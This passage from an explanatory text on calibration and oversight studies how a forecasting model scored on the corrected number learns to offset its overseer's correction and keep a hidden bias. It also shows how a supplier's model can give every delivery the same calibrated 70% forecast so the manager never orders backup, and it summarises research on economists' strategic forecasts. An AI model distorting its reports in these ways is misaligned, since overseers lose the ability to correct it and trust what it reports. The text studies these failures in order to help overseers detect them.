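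### When the forecaster anticipates the correction

A forecaster may also learn how the overseer corrects its reports. It may then have a reason to change them, depending on whether the original or corrected report determines its reward. The reports can change without any intention to deceive, because training favors whichever reports score higher.

Suppose 70% of deliveries of a certain kind arrive on time. In the first round, the model sincerely estimates 75% and reports it. The manager finds the five-point bias and announces that she will subtract five points from future reports. The table shows what happens in the second round if the model has discovered its mistake by then and if it hasn't.

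| Model's own estimate in round two | If scored on the raw report | If scored on the corrected number |
|---|---|---|
| Still 75% | Reports 75%, corrected to 70% | Reports 80%, corrected to 75% |
| Now 70% | Reports 70%, corrected to 65% | Reports 75%, corrected to 70% |

A model scored on the corrected number will choose its report so that the corrected number equals its own estimate. If it hasn't discovered its mistake, this cancels the correction and leaves the manager with the original bias of five points. The record now shows a gap of ten. If she refits the map and subtracts ten, the model's best report becomes 85%, and she gets 75% again. Refitting doesn't remove the bias because her map always describes how the model responded to the previous map.

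If the model has discovered its mistake, scoring the corrected number works better at first. The model allows for the correction in its report, and the manager gets 70%, whereas a model scored on the raw report has its bias corrected twice. Each of the two failures in the table adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the Brier score. But the manager can detect the double correction, because her record will show that raw forecasts of 70% come true 70% of the time, and she can then drop the map. If she scores the corrected number instead, the improved model keeps reporting 75%, so its record looks as biased as before, and anyone else who uses the raw report is misled by five percentage points.

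Scoring the raw report teaches the model to remove its own errors, whereas scoring the corrected number teaches it to predict the manager's correction as well as the delivery. Scoring the corrected number might work if the correction is a fixed, strictly increasing function that both sides know and nobody plans to drop. But if the correction turns different forecasts into the same number, as isotonic regression can, the model may have no way to make the corrected number match its estimate. The manager should therefore normally base the model's reward on its raw report.

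An overseer can sometimes recover a model's own estimate from a distorted report. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose report depends partly on its own estimate and partly on a number it has just heard from someone else. Suppose it estimates 80%, hears 60% and reports 74%, because it gives its own estimate a weight of 0.7 and the other number 0.3. They prove, in a simplified setting, that a map fitted to the report and the number the model heard can recover the 80% exactly. Different estimates must lead to different reports, and the distortion must stay the same while the overseer collects enough outcomes to learn the map. The distortion won't stay the same if the model adapts to each new map.

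#### Strategic reporting by economists

Professional forecasters may have their own reasons to misreport what they believe. In *Biased Surveys* (2023), Gemmi and Valchev studied how participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters respond to private and public information. They regressed each forecaster's errors on that forecaster's latest revision and on a measure of public news, such as the survey's previous average forecast. The forecasters reacted too strongly to their private information and too weakly to public information.

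Gemmi and Valchev argue that forecasters want to be right when their rivals are wrong, so they move their reports away from what everyone knows. The survey is anonymous, but participants appear to submit the same forecasts they publish under their own names. Two further results support this explanation. The Federal Reserve staff, who don't compete in the same market, show no such pattern. The survey's forecasters also underweight the previous average forecast more than other public data, as they would if they wanted to stand out.

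The evidence is still indirect, because nobody observes the forecasters' real beliefs. Bianchi and colleagues explain a similar pattern as excessive trust in one's own judgement, and the Fed staff may differ from commercial forecasters in more than their incentives. The study also concerns competition with rivals, so it doesn't show that forecasters offset corrections they expect. Still, it gives an overseer a reason to find out what a forecaster gains from its reports, as she would if she suspected it of deliberately predicting too high because of an asymmetric penalty.

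Strategic reporting can make an average of forecasts more accurate, even though it makes each forecast worse. Forecasters exaggerate their private information, and the errors in that information largely cancel in the average. In Gemmi and Valchev's estimated model, strategic reporting makes the average forecast 30% to 100% more precise than an average of sincere beliefs would be. An overseer who corrected each forecaster separately before averaging could lose this benefit.

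#### Calibrated but misleading

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that a forecaster judged only on calibration can still mislead by deliberately giving the same forecast to cases with different probabilities. Suppose again that half of the deliveries have a 90% chance of arriving on time and half have a 50% chance, and that the manager orders backup stock whenever the forecast is below 70%. A supplier's model that is rewarded more when she orders no backup could forecast 70% for every delivery. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and she would never order backup. The Brier score would be worse than with honest forecasts, but she would notice only if she could compare it with another forecaster's score or an earlier score from the same model.
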